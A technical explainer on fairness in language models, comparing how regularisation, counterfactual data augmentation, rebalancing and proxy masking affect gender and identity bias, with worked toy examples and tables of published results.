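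For corpus A, the model also needs a constant $b$, added to $wx$, to represent the general preference for "he". The best fit has $w=0$ and $b=\ln 0.5=-0.69$. An L2 penalty has no effect on $w$, which is already 0, and it usually excludes constants such as $b$, as Helmbold and Long (2016) note in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, so the prediction stays at 0.33. A penalty that included $b$ would move the prediction towards 0.50.

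### Dropout as an adaptive L2 penalty

Suppose that, at each training step, dropout sets the input $x$ to zero with probability $q$, and otherwise divides it by $1-q$ to keep its average size the same. When the input is zero, the model predicts 0.50 whatever the weight, so those steps have no effect on $w$. In the other steps, the best fit to corpus B has $w/(1-q)=\ln 4$, so the trained weight is $w=(1-q)\ln 4$. After training, the input is no longer divided by $1-q$, so dropout of 10% gives a prediction of 0.78, and dropout of 50% gives 0.67. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) gives the general formula behind this calculation.

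Dropout doesn't change the base rate in corpus A. It switches off inputs, and the constant $b$ isn't an input, so the model still predicts "she" with probability 0.33.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that in logistic models with many inputs, dropout acts approximately like an L2 penalty with a different strength for each weight. Averaged over $n$ training sentences, the penalty is

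$$\frac{q}{2(1-q)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ in sentence $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. Because $x_{ij}$ is zero in sentences that lack the word, dropout penalises a word's weight only where the word occurs, whereas plain L2 applies the same penalty however rare the word is.

The difference is large for rare words. The table shows the predictions of "she" for a nurse after a developer adds sentences about other subjects to corpus B, with $x=0$ and equal numbers of each pronoun.

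| Share of sentences that mention either job | L2 penalty, $\lambda'=0.01$ | Dropout, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

As the jobs become rarer, the data have less influence on the weight, but the L2 penalty shrinks it just as strongly. With dropout, the influence of the data and the regularisation weaken together. An L2 penalty may therefore seem to remove stereotypes about rare words only because it prevents the model from learning much about those words. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that weight decay mainly harms predictions of rare tokens.

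Wager and colleagues tested the prediction about rare inputs in a simulation with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. On test examples containing a useful input, the model was right 73% of the time with dropout and 66% with L2. Over all test examples, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with L2. They caution that dropout favours a rare input only if the model can make confident predictions whenever that input is active.

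Confidence matters because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even prediction but only 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. Dropout therefore penalises strong stereotypes relatively lightly. If 99 in 100 nurses were "she" and 99 in 100 engineers were "he", 10% dropout would leave the prediction for a nurse at 0.98, while an L2 penalty of 0.01 would lower it to 0.96. The approximation becomes unreliable for large weights, but Helmbold and Long's exact analysis supports this conclusion for a single input. The dropout penalty on one weight never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69), while an L2 penalty grows without limit.

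The contrast would be greater if the corpus had no exceptions, so that every nurse was "she" and every engineer "he". The unpenalised loss would then keep falling as the weight grew, so no finite weight would be best. An L2 penalty of 0.01 would stop the prediction from rising above 0.97, but dropout would not stop it. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) makes the same distinction between L2 and dropout. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that a linear model has a unique, finite best fit on the part of the data that it can't separate perfectly, which is the situation in corpus B. Deep networks can often fit every training example, including the exceptions, so the optimum of 0.80 may not exist for them.

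### Where the analogy with deep networks stops

Wager and colleagues left open whether dropout has a similarly simple form in neural networks, and later work found no general equivalence with L2. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) reports that, with one hidden layer, dropout leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm, which measures the size of a whole matrix rather than of each weight. Helmbold and Long found that in deeper networks the penalty depends on the labels, can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and can even be negative. In one tiny network, the average squared error was 54 with dropout and 64 without, so dropout favoured that network's weights.

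Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, replaced dropout with a penalty derived for two-layer networks in a small image-recognition transformer. Transformers are the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. When the penalty was applied only to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, accuracy was 86%, about the same as with ordinary dropout. When they also applied it to parts of the attention mechanism, accuracy fell to between 47% and 61%. The penalty treats features independently, whereas attention multiplies them together.

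Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, studied language models and found that dropout has two effects. It changes the average loss that training minimises, as an L2 penalty does, and it also adds random noise to each weight update, which an L2 penalty does not. When they averaged several random versions of dropout before each update, the noise fell but the average loss being minimised stayed the same, and the models performed worse on validation data. Adding the noise back restored the performance.

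In their analysis, as in the simple picture, the penalty from dropout depends on the data and is largest for words to which the model assigns an intermediate probability. The figures of 0.78 and 0.67 do not apply to BERT, because its dropout switches off hidden units and attention weights rather than whole words. Many units probably share the information that a sentence is about a nurse, so switching off a few may leave the association easy to recover from the rest.

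### Why less bias can mean a higher loss

The one-weight model also shows how much validation loss rises when a remedy works. If the held-out text has the same skew as corpus B, a model that predicts "she" for a nurse with probability $p$, and "he" for an engineer with the same probability, has an average loss on the pronoun of

$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.8$, where it equals 0.500. An even split gives 0.693, so removing the association completely adds 0.193 for each such pronoun.

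| Remedy | "She" for a nurse, corpus A | "She" for a nurse, corpus B | Pronoun loss on text skewed like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| Equal totals | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| Swapped pronouns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| L2 penalty, $\lambda'=0.01$ | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.501 |
| L2 penalty, $\lambda'=0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.522 |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.502 |
| Dropout, 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.544 |
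| Targeted penalty, strength 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.684 |

If the developer also adds swapped copies to the held-out data, the ranking reverses. The even model still has a loss of 0.693, but the model that predicts 0.80 now has a loss of 0.916.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide how much removing bias worsens predictions of particular tokens. If one token in 100 is a pronoun of this kind, a rise of 0.193 in the loss on that token adds only 0.002 to the average. Lu and colleagues note that their alterations "necessarily reduce performance" on the original text, but the effect they measured was tiny. Their 85% reduction in bias raised perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss, from 83.39 to 83.63, an increase of 0.003 in an average loss of 4.42.

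A larger rise in average loss isn't necessarily caused by equality either. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) used a targeted penalty to pull BERT models towards an even gender split for each profession. Measured bias fell by more than 98%, and the loss on hidden words in ordinary text rose by 2.3% to 14.5%. For the standard version of BERT, the loss on one test corpus rose from 0.474 to 0.496 with the even split, and to 0.505 when the same type of penalty pulled the model towards the real gender split in the US workforce. The runs differed in length, so this isn't a clean comparison, but some of the increase probably came from fine-tuning on short template sentences rather than from the even split.

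A regulariser, by contrast, can lower validation loss without removing the bias. Suppose the training set is a small sample from text with corpus B's skew, and by chance nine of its ten nurses are "she" and nine of its ten engineers are "he". Without a penalty, the model predicts "she" for a nurse at 0.90, and its loss on held-out text is 0.545. An L2 penalty of 0.072 lowers the prediction to 0.80 and the loss to 0.500. The penalty has corrected the exaggeration caused by the small sample, but the model now reproduces the association in the wider text exactly.

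In Wei and colleagues' experiments, dropout improved validation perplexity by reducing overfitting, but this improvement does not show whether the models' stereotypes weakened.

A theoretical result suggests that correcting exaggeration may still be worthwhile. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analysed linear regression with an L2 penalty on data from two groups. A single model trained on both groups can have a larger gap in error between them than two models trained separately, one on each group. The paper found that there may be a best penalty strength, or a best time to stop training, that avoids this amplification. Avoiding it does not close the gap that the separate models would have.

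## How to balance the fine-tuning data

Before changing any text, a developer has to decide whether to make the groups equal in number across the whole data set or within each label or context, such as the biographies of surgeons or the sentences that mention a nurse.

### Balancing totals or balancing within labels

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested both options on online biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, from which a classifier has to predict each person's profession. They deleted biographies at random to reach one of three targets. The gap in the table is the root mean square difference between women's and men's true positive rates, in percentage points.

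| Target | Biographies left | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Women and men equal overall | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Equal within each profession | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal within each profession, and all professions the same size | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Equalising the total number of biographies for each gender had almost no effect, because the totals were nearly equal to begin with and the individual professions stayed skewed. Balancing the genders within each profession cut the gap by 39%, but it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and discarded 86% of the data. Making the professions the same size as well left only about 90 biographies for each combination of gender and profession, because every combination had to be cut to the size of the rarest.

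Han and colleagues also used 100,000 tweets with an artificial skew much like that of corpus B in the previous section. Half resembled African American English and half Standard American English, but the former made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The totals were already equal, so balancing them would have changed nothing, but balancing the dialects within each label cut the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. In both experiments the researchers trained small classifiers on representations from a pre-trained model whose weights stayed fixed, so the results might differ with full fine-tuning.

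Balancing within every label also equalises the totals, which makes it the safer choice against association skew. Equalising the totals alone is enough if the counts show only frequency skew, and it usually preserves more data. If only one label is an advantage, such as an invitation to a job interview, Han and colleagues' method balances within that label only. In text without labels, the developer can balance the contexts of the words with the highest co-occurrence bias scores.

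### Removing, repeating and swapping

The table applies the main procedures to corpus B, which has 100 sentences about nurses and 100 about engineers.

| Procedure | Total sentences | Nurse: "she" / "he" | Engineer: "she" / "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
| Remove examples within each job | 80 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Repeat examples within each job | 320 | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 |
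| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 400 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Swap a random half of the sentences | 200 | about 50 / 50 | about 50 / 50 |
| Swap every sentence, keep no originals | 200 | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 |

Removing examples of the over-represented group shortens training and adds no artificial text. It suits large data sets in which even the smaller group has plenty of examples. Repeating examples of the smaller group keeps all the data, but the model may memorise the repeated sentences. For example, to balance 20 sentences about male nurses against 80 about female nurses, the model must see each of the 20 four times. Repetition is the better choice when data are scarce and swapping one group's terms for the other's would produce nonsense. Giving the smaller group's examples a larger weight in the loss has a similar effect without adding sentences.

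Both methods balance only the contexts the developer has counted. If the text calls female nurses "caring" and male nurses "skilled", equalising the numbers of female and male nurses will not remove that difference.

Two-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps every original sentence and adds a copy with the group terms swapped and the label unchanged. Every context then occurs equally often with each term of a pair, including contexts that nobody thought to count. CDA is the right choice when the groups have clear word pairs and the budget allows for longer training.

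Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, trained a small recurrent language model on newspaper articles and measured how unevenly it predicted male and female words after phrases such as "The doctor is a". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) roughly halved the average log ratio between the probabilities of male and female words, from 1.45 to 0.70, while perplexity barely changed, from 117.8 to 118.0. Some bias therefore remained in the model even when the data was exactly balanced.

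In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) objected that duplication produces unnatural text statistics, because almost every word count becomes even and hardly any word occurs exactly once. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the terms in each document with probability one half and adds no copies. Swapping either all of a document's terms or none keeps its pronouns consistent.

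Substitution adds no training time, but it balances the data only on average. With 100 separate sentences about nurses, the number containing "she" will usually fall between 40 and 60. With ten sentences, it could easily be three or seven, so two-sided CDA is safer for small data sets.

### One-sided CDA and over-correction

One-sided CDA uses swapped sentences without their originals. It can over-correct, reversing an association instead of equalising it. Researchers use the name for two different designs, which over-correct for different reasons.

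Webster and colleagues continued pre-training existing models on swapped sentences alone. This has some logic because the models had already seen ordinary text with the original skew. But the swapped text has the opposite skew, so the model is balanced only briefly before further training skews it the other way. The researchers found that this design changed gendered correlations more than two-sided CDA did, but made some correlations between gender and profession negative.

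Görge and colleagues instead replaced terms for the larger group with terms for the smaller one, and never the reverse. Suppose a corpus has 100 nurse sentences and 350 engineer sentences, and a developer changes some of the "he" sentences to "she".

| | Nurse sentences with "she" | Engineer sentences with "she" | All sentences with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| A quarter of "he" sentences changed | 85% | 40% | 50% |
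| Half of "he" sentences changed | 90% | 60% | 67% |

Changing a quarter of the sentences makes the pronoun totals equal and weakens the stereotype about engineers, but it strengthens the one about nurses. Changing half also reverses the stereotype about engineers and makes "she" the majority pronoun overall.

Görge and colleagues' fine-tuned models followed this pattern. Their simple version changed sentences containing male terms with a probability of one half. A more careful version aimed for equal totals and checked each swap. Both also removed strongly stereotyped sentences. They then asked the models to complete phrases such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 1,000 times for stereotypically female jobs and 1,000 times for stereotypically male ones. The table shows the female share of the gendered terms in the completions, converted from their scores. The control model was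 trained on unaltered text, and the last column is for a neutral version of the corpus, discussed below.

| Model | Jobs | Control | Simple swaps | Checked swaps | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Female | 85% | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| | Male | 29% | 85% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Female | 72% | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| | Male | 19% | 59% | 51% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Female | 60% | 85% | 74% | 55% |
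| | Male | 20% | 64% | 47% | 23% |

Checked swaps brought completions for male jobs close to equality in both Llama models. But each kind of swap made completions for female jobs more stereotyped in all three models, and simple swaps reversed the stereotype for male jobs. Görge and colleagues attribute the difference between male and female jobs to swapping in only one direction and to the removal of strong stereotypes. Swapping in both directions avoids the problem because it also makes some of the female nurses in the data male.

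The Demographic Representation score can hide such a reversal because it measures how uneven the split is without showing which gender has the larger share. Simple swaps lowered the score from 0.216 to 0.121, which looks like an improvement. But 0.121 means a split of 62% to 38%, and female terms were probably the new majority, since changing half of the male terms in this corpus would raise the female share from 28% to roughly 64%.

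### How swaps go wrong

A program that exchanges words from a list will produce several kinds of error.

| Problem | Original | Faulty result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | Her teacher was proud of her. | Him teacher was proud of him. | Use part-of-speech tags to choose between "his" and "him" |
| False fact | The lady is pregnant. | The man is pregnant. | Skip the sentence |
| Grammatical gender | El ingeniero alemán es muy experto. | El ingeniera alemán es muy experto. | Change every word that must agree: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" |
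| Name left unchanged | Tom said he was an executive. | Tom said she was an executive. | Swap the name too |
| No natural opposite | She taught at a Catholic school. | She taught at a muni school. | Choose a suitable term, or resample instead |
| Incomplete word list | Maria is a nurse. | Maria is a nurse. | Add names to the list |

Lu and colleagues' cautious version of CDA leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues showed that this can reinforce a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and then uses "he", the program copies the passage unchanged, so the data set contains the stereotype twice.

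They therefore paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching them by how common they were and how strongly they indicated gender. Matching only by how common the names were could pair "Taylor" with "John", which would turn some male Taylors into male Johns. Matching only by gender could replace "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would make "Sybil" a new marker of male contexts. They also used name-recognition software to help distinguish people called Rose or Mark from the ordinary words.

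Including names made a large difference in word vectors trained on news text. On a test of gender associations with art and maths words, the effect size was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 with plain swaps and 1.16 with Lu and colleagues' cautious rule. With names included, it was −0.49 using duplication and −0.19 using substitution, and neither value was statistically significant. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the bias remained significant even with names included, at about 1.05. Word vectors are an older technology than fine-tuned language models, so these figures mainly show how much bias a short word list can miss.

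Webster and colleagues tested incomplete lists. They continued BERT's pre-training with CDA applied only to names beginning with A to M, replacing each with a name of random gender. They then counted the words that the model predicted significantly more often for one gender. The average number of these words per sentence template fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for the treated names, but only from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z. Some of the benefit spread to words outside the list, but most did not.

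Swapping gendered words from a list is not enough in languages with grammatical gender, because other words in the sentence must agree with the swapped noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a system that analyses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and generates their new forms. It produced the correct form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

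Those averages include many words that needed no change. The system found only about 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and writer"), for example, it could change the engineer's gender but not the writer's. Even so, training on its output reduced gender stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages, without making the models less grammatical.

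Swaps for age and religion fail more often than swaps for gender. A person checked 100 of Görge and colleagues' sentences for each method and judged the simple program's decisions correct 40% of the time for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. English pronouns reveal gender even when it is irrelevant, but writers rarely mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the sentence.

Their careful version skips sentences containing years or political and historical keywords. A language model chooses most of the replacement words, and a model then checks the result for grammar and truth. The share of correct decisions, including decisions to leave a sentence alone, rose to 77%, 78% and 46%. But the program changed only 1,200 sentences about religion instead of 6,100, and the representation score fell only from 0.409 to 0.378. For such groups, resampling or collecting new text is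 usually more practical.

Automatic checks also miss errors. One accepted sentence described a real male investor, who wanted to split California into six states, as a woman. The instructions for choosing words even gave "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a good replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk.

### Context-aware CDA

Parihar and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a corpus of news commentary, then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase each result with more context. They aimed to protect the smaller target model's language ability by making the text closer to its pre-training data.

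They then removed the 30% of rewritten sentences about which the target model was most uncertain. Their measure was semantic entropy, which counts differences in meaning and ignores differences in wording. For each rewritten sentence $x$, they sampled several rewordings, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_j \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of rewordings and $p(C_j \mid x)$ is the total probability of the meaning to which rewording $j$ belongs. If all the rewordings mean the same thing, the score is zero. If they divide evenly between two equally probable meanings, it is 0.69.

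The table gives the results on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal stereotype score is 50.

| Model | Training | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Pre-trained only | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| | Context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | Pre-trained only | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
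| | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| | Context-aware CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11.5 points and GPT-2's by 7.9, while the context-aware version lowered them by only 1.2 and 2.2. The evidence that the context-aware version also removes more bias is weak. BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores of 54.96 and 53.43 correspond to 144 and 140 of the 262 gender items, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two methods performed about equally well on true positive rates for the online biographies.

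The experiment had no plain fine-tuning control, and Parihar and colleagues chose the 30% cut-off after comparing it with 20% and 40% on the same benchmarks, so the final scores may overstate how well the method works. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a larger model must rewrite every swapped sentence and the bias scores stabilised only after 75 to 85 passes through the data. It makes most sense for a model that has to generate fluent text and has lost fluency with plain CDA.

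Fine-tuning on a small, carefully balanced data set takes much less computation. Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences from two bias data sets, which paired professions with both pronouns and stereotypes with their opposites. They updated only 0.66% of the model's weights, and each pass took nine seconds on one graphics card. The overall StereoSet stereotype score fell only from 61.9 to 61.0. One of the two data sets was CrowS-Pairs, so a developer who copies this approach can't also test with it.

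### Neutral words and filtering

Neutral rewriting replaces "he" and "she" with "they", and words such as "policeman" with "police officer". It reduces the number of gendered terms but doesn't make the remaining male and female terms equal in number. In the neutral version of Görge and colleagues' corpus, the representation score fell by a third, to 0.145, and male terms were still the majority.

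Gender-neutral rewriting adds no sentences, but it can make "they" ambiguous, and it removes information that some tasks need. It also provides no examples that contradict a stereotype from pre-training. This may be why the neutral text raised the female share for male jobs by only three percentage points in the two Llama models, though it rose by 17 points in Qwen. Neutral rewriting suits tasks in which gender is irrelevant, such as sorting customer complaints by product.

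Filtering removes sentences that state a stereotype outright, such as "men are only interested in sex". It doesn't equalise anything, so it should be used alongside another procedure. Görge and colleagues had one language model flag possible stereotypes and a larger one identify features such as whether the sentence generalises about a group. They then used a formula to turn these features into a score from 0 to 1. For gender, they removed 13,452 of about 510,000 relevant sentences, or 2.6%.

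The data loss is small, but a language model has to process every relevant sentence and will make mistakes. On 134 annotated sentences from the corpus, the method was right 80% of the time. It gave the plain description "he's a muslim somali immigrant" a score of 0.72, above the removal threshold. It can also miss a stereotype spread over two sentences. Filtering is most useful before training a model that writes text. A toxicity classifier needs stereotyped sentences, correctly labelled, in its training data to learn to recognise them.

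### What to recount after balancing

1. **Group totals.** Report each group's share as well as the representation score, to reveal whether the majority has changed.
2. **Labels and contexts.** Recount the groups within each label and near the words that were most skewed at the start. Check stereotypically female and male contexts separately.
3. **Distinct examples.** Count how many different sentences remain for each group, since repeated sentences add no new information.
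4. **Words outside the list.** Look for names, unpaired words such as "pregnant" and other signals of group membership that still occur unevenly.
5. **Errors.** Read at least 100 changed sentences for each attribute, and check that their labels are still correct.
6. **Held-out data.** Make sure that no validation sentence has a swapped or repeated copy in the training set, which would make validation loss look too low. Splitting the data before balancing prevents this.

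## Why balanced data can leave a pre-trained model biased

A developer can balance the fine-tuning data and still end up with a model about as biased as before. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) showed this with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned it to predict occupations from De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset of online biographies, with the pronouns deleted, and to detect toxicity in Dixon and colleagues' dataset of Wikipedia comments. They measured the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates in each of 28 occupations, and the false positive rate for comments mentioning each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

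Skew in the fine-tuning data predicted this downstream bias much better than RoBERTa's original bias did. The pre-trained model's pronoun preferences explained only 3% of the variation across occupations. Adding each occupation's share of women in the fine-tuning data raised this to 50%. For the comments, RoBERTa's original bias explained 7% of the variation, and adding the share of each term's mentions that were toxic raised this to 29%.

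Steed and colleagues balanced their data by deleting biographies of the more common gender within each occupation until the numbers were equal, but this barely reduced the bias. The biases with and without rebalancing had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation could be this high even if balancing had reduced bias evenly across all occupations, but the researchers also plotted the gaps at every stage from no balancing to full balancing, and the gaps hardly changed. Han and colleagues had more success with the same kind of balancing, but they did not fine-tune the whole model.

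For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues removed all comments that mentioned the identity terms, but the biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. Removal worked only when the model started from random weights, where the correlation fell to 0.09. But giving up pre-training is rarely practical. Without it, accuracy on the unaltered comments fell from 94% to 67%.

### How skew can predict bias that balancing does not remove

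An occupation's share of women is a rough indicator of how people write about that occupation. Deleting biographies changes the share but not the text of the remaining ones. Suppose 40% of female surgeons' biographies and 10% of male surgeons' mention patient care, while 70% of biographies of nurses of either gender do. A classifier is trained on 100 biographies from each occupation and has only this clue to tell surgeons from nurses.

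| | 15 female and 85 male surgeons | 50 female and 50 male surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons' biographies that mention patient care | 14.5 | 25 |
| Nurses' biographies that mention patient care | 70 | 70 |
| Probability of "surgeon" if a biography mentions it | 17% | 26% |
| Female surgeons classified as nurses | 40% | 40% |
| Male surgeons classified as nurses | 10% | 10% |

Balancing raises the probability of "surgeon" for these biographies, but not enough to change the decision, so the gap stays at 30 percentage points.

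Balancing does remove the bias from a clue that depends only on gender. Suppose a dataset has as many surgeons as nurses, and in both jobs 60% of women's biographies and 5% of men's mention a husband. If 15% of the surgeons and 90% of the nurses are women, a biography that mentions a husband has a 20% probability of belonging to a surgeon. With equal numbers of women and men in each job, the probability is 50%, so the clue no longer favours either job.

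Pre-training creates a different problem, which explains why removing comments failed. During fine-tuning, the classifier learns to flag text whose internal representation resembles that of an insult. If "gay" often appeared as an insult in the pre-training text, its representation may already be similar enough for the classifier to flag it. Removing every comment that contains "gay" leaves no training example to correct this. Steed and colleagues offer a similar explanation and report that their model flagged a text containing only the word "gay". In a model with random starting weights, the representation of an unseen word has no particular connection with insults.

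Adding harmless comments, as Dixon and colleagues did, at least gives the model examples that contradict the association, but their results may not carry over to pre-trained models.

### Proxy words

A proxy word reveals a person's group without naming it. In a biography without pronouns, "husband" still suggests that the subject is a woman. If a developer deletes the group terms but leaves the labels unevenly distributed across groups, a model can learn the same skew from the proxies.

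Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, suggested that pre-training makes this problem worse. BERT learns to predict a masked "gay" from the words around it, and to predict those words from "gay" when they are masked. The word and its neighbours therefore become signals for each other before fine-tuning begins.

To find proxies in the fine-tuning data, they used normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

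$$\text{nPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of texts that contain each word, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both. The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that always occur together. If "gay" appears in 1% of comments, an insult in 2% and both in 0.5%, the two words appear together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.61.

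Rare words can get high scores by accident. A word that occurs only once in 100,000 comments scores 0.40 if that occurrence is next to "gay". In the Wikipedia comments, the top proxies for "gay" included insults and the words "homophobia" and "sexuality", all of which are plausible. But the list for "muslim" included "divorce-divorce-divorce", and the one for "jewish" included "tautological". Developers should therefore set a minimum word frequency and read the list before using it.

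Panda and colleagues replaced the group terms and their strongest proxies with BERT's [MASK] token, then fine-tuned the model on the masked text. They ran each version with five random seeds. In the table, the biography gap is again the root mean square gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. The false positive rates are averages across identity terms.

| Words masked in the training data | Biography accuracy | Biography gap | False positives, template sentences | False positives, real comments |
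|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 14.5 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Group terms | 85.9% | 10.3 | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| A random 30% of words | 85.4% | 11.0 | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Group terms and proxies | 84.4% | 8.8 | 1.8% | 1.7% |

For toxicity, only masking the proxies made a substantial difference. The biographies give weaker support to the proxy explanation, because masking group terms alone produced most of the improvement and masking random words did almost as well.

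Cleaning proxies also removes useful information. "Software" occurred more often in men's biographies, but it helps to identify software engineers, which may partly explain why accuracy fell by 1.6 points. On real comments that mentioned identity groups, average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false positives halved, so the filter probably missed more toxic comments. The method is also unsuitable for training a model to write, because the training text would be full of gaps.

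*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* repeated Steed and colleagues' experiments with BERT but found proxies in a different way. Equalising the pronouns again made no difference. The researchers then searched BERT's representations for words close to "he" or "she", checked by hand that they were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The pre-trained model's bias then fell in every occupation. Unlike a count of co-occurrences, this method can find gendered words that rarely occur near a pronoun.

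### Balanced data in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with little more than 100 million weights. Görge and colleagues tested larger models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion weights, in December 2025. They used only sentences with gendered terms from the corpus of web pages, news and Wikipedia described earlier. They compared each pre-trained model with versions trained on balanced data and with a plain fine-tuning control, which used a data set of about the same size.

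They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. They used a rank of 16, so adapting a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns meant training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained the models for ten passes through the data, with a weight decay of 0.01 and no dropout.

The researchers used four standard bias tests. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts the same sentences when they are about a disadvantaged group and when they are about the majority group. A negative score means bias against the disadvantaged group. HONEST measures how often the model completes a sentence with something hurtful. The third test was a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The fourth, BBQ, tests whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer questions that the context doesn't answer. The occupation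 test is the same as in the previous section, but its scores here measure how far the gendered words are from an even split. HellaSwag measures common sense rather than bias.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why the control matters.

| Test | Best value | Pre-trained | Control | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | Low | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
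| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Occupation test, stereotypically female jobs | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Occupation test, stereotypically male jobs | 0 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.14 (reversed) | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | High | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Both kinds of balanced data seem to reduce bias on all four standard tests when compared with the pre-trained model, but both did worse than the control on three of them. Ordinary fine-tuning had produced most of the apparent benefit, as well as the loss of common-sense reasoning.

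The standard tests do not establish that balancing increased bias. RedditBias reports a t value, and values between about −2 and 2 are compatible with no bias. The differences between −1.16, −1.41 and −1.55 could therefore be noise, although the control also had the best of these three scores in both smaller models. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests a test of 320 items and a standard error of about 2.7 points. Görge and colleagues also used a fixed random seed, so their results do not show how much the scores would vary between runs.

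The occupation test gives much clearer evidence that the balanced data changed the model. With checked swaps, the score for stereotypically male jobs fell from 0.30 to 0.03, a drop too large to attribute to chance in the sampled completions. The swaps also over-corrected, raising the score for stereotypically female jobs from 0.10 to 0.24.

Görge and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mixed results. Their 18.7 million tokens of fine-tuning data, far less than the pre-training data, may have been too little to override what the models had already learned. Filtering out stereotypes doesn't provide examples that contradict them. The tests also measure different things, and a swap that puts "she" near "engineer" has no obvious effect on hurtful completions. The researchers recommend changing the data to target biases already found in the model.

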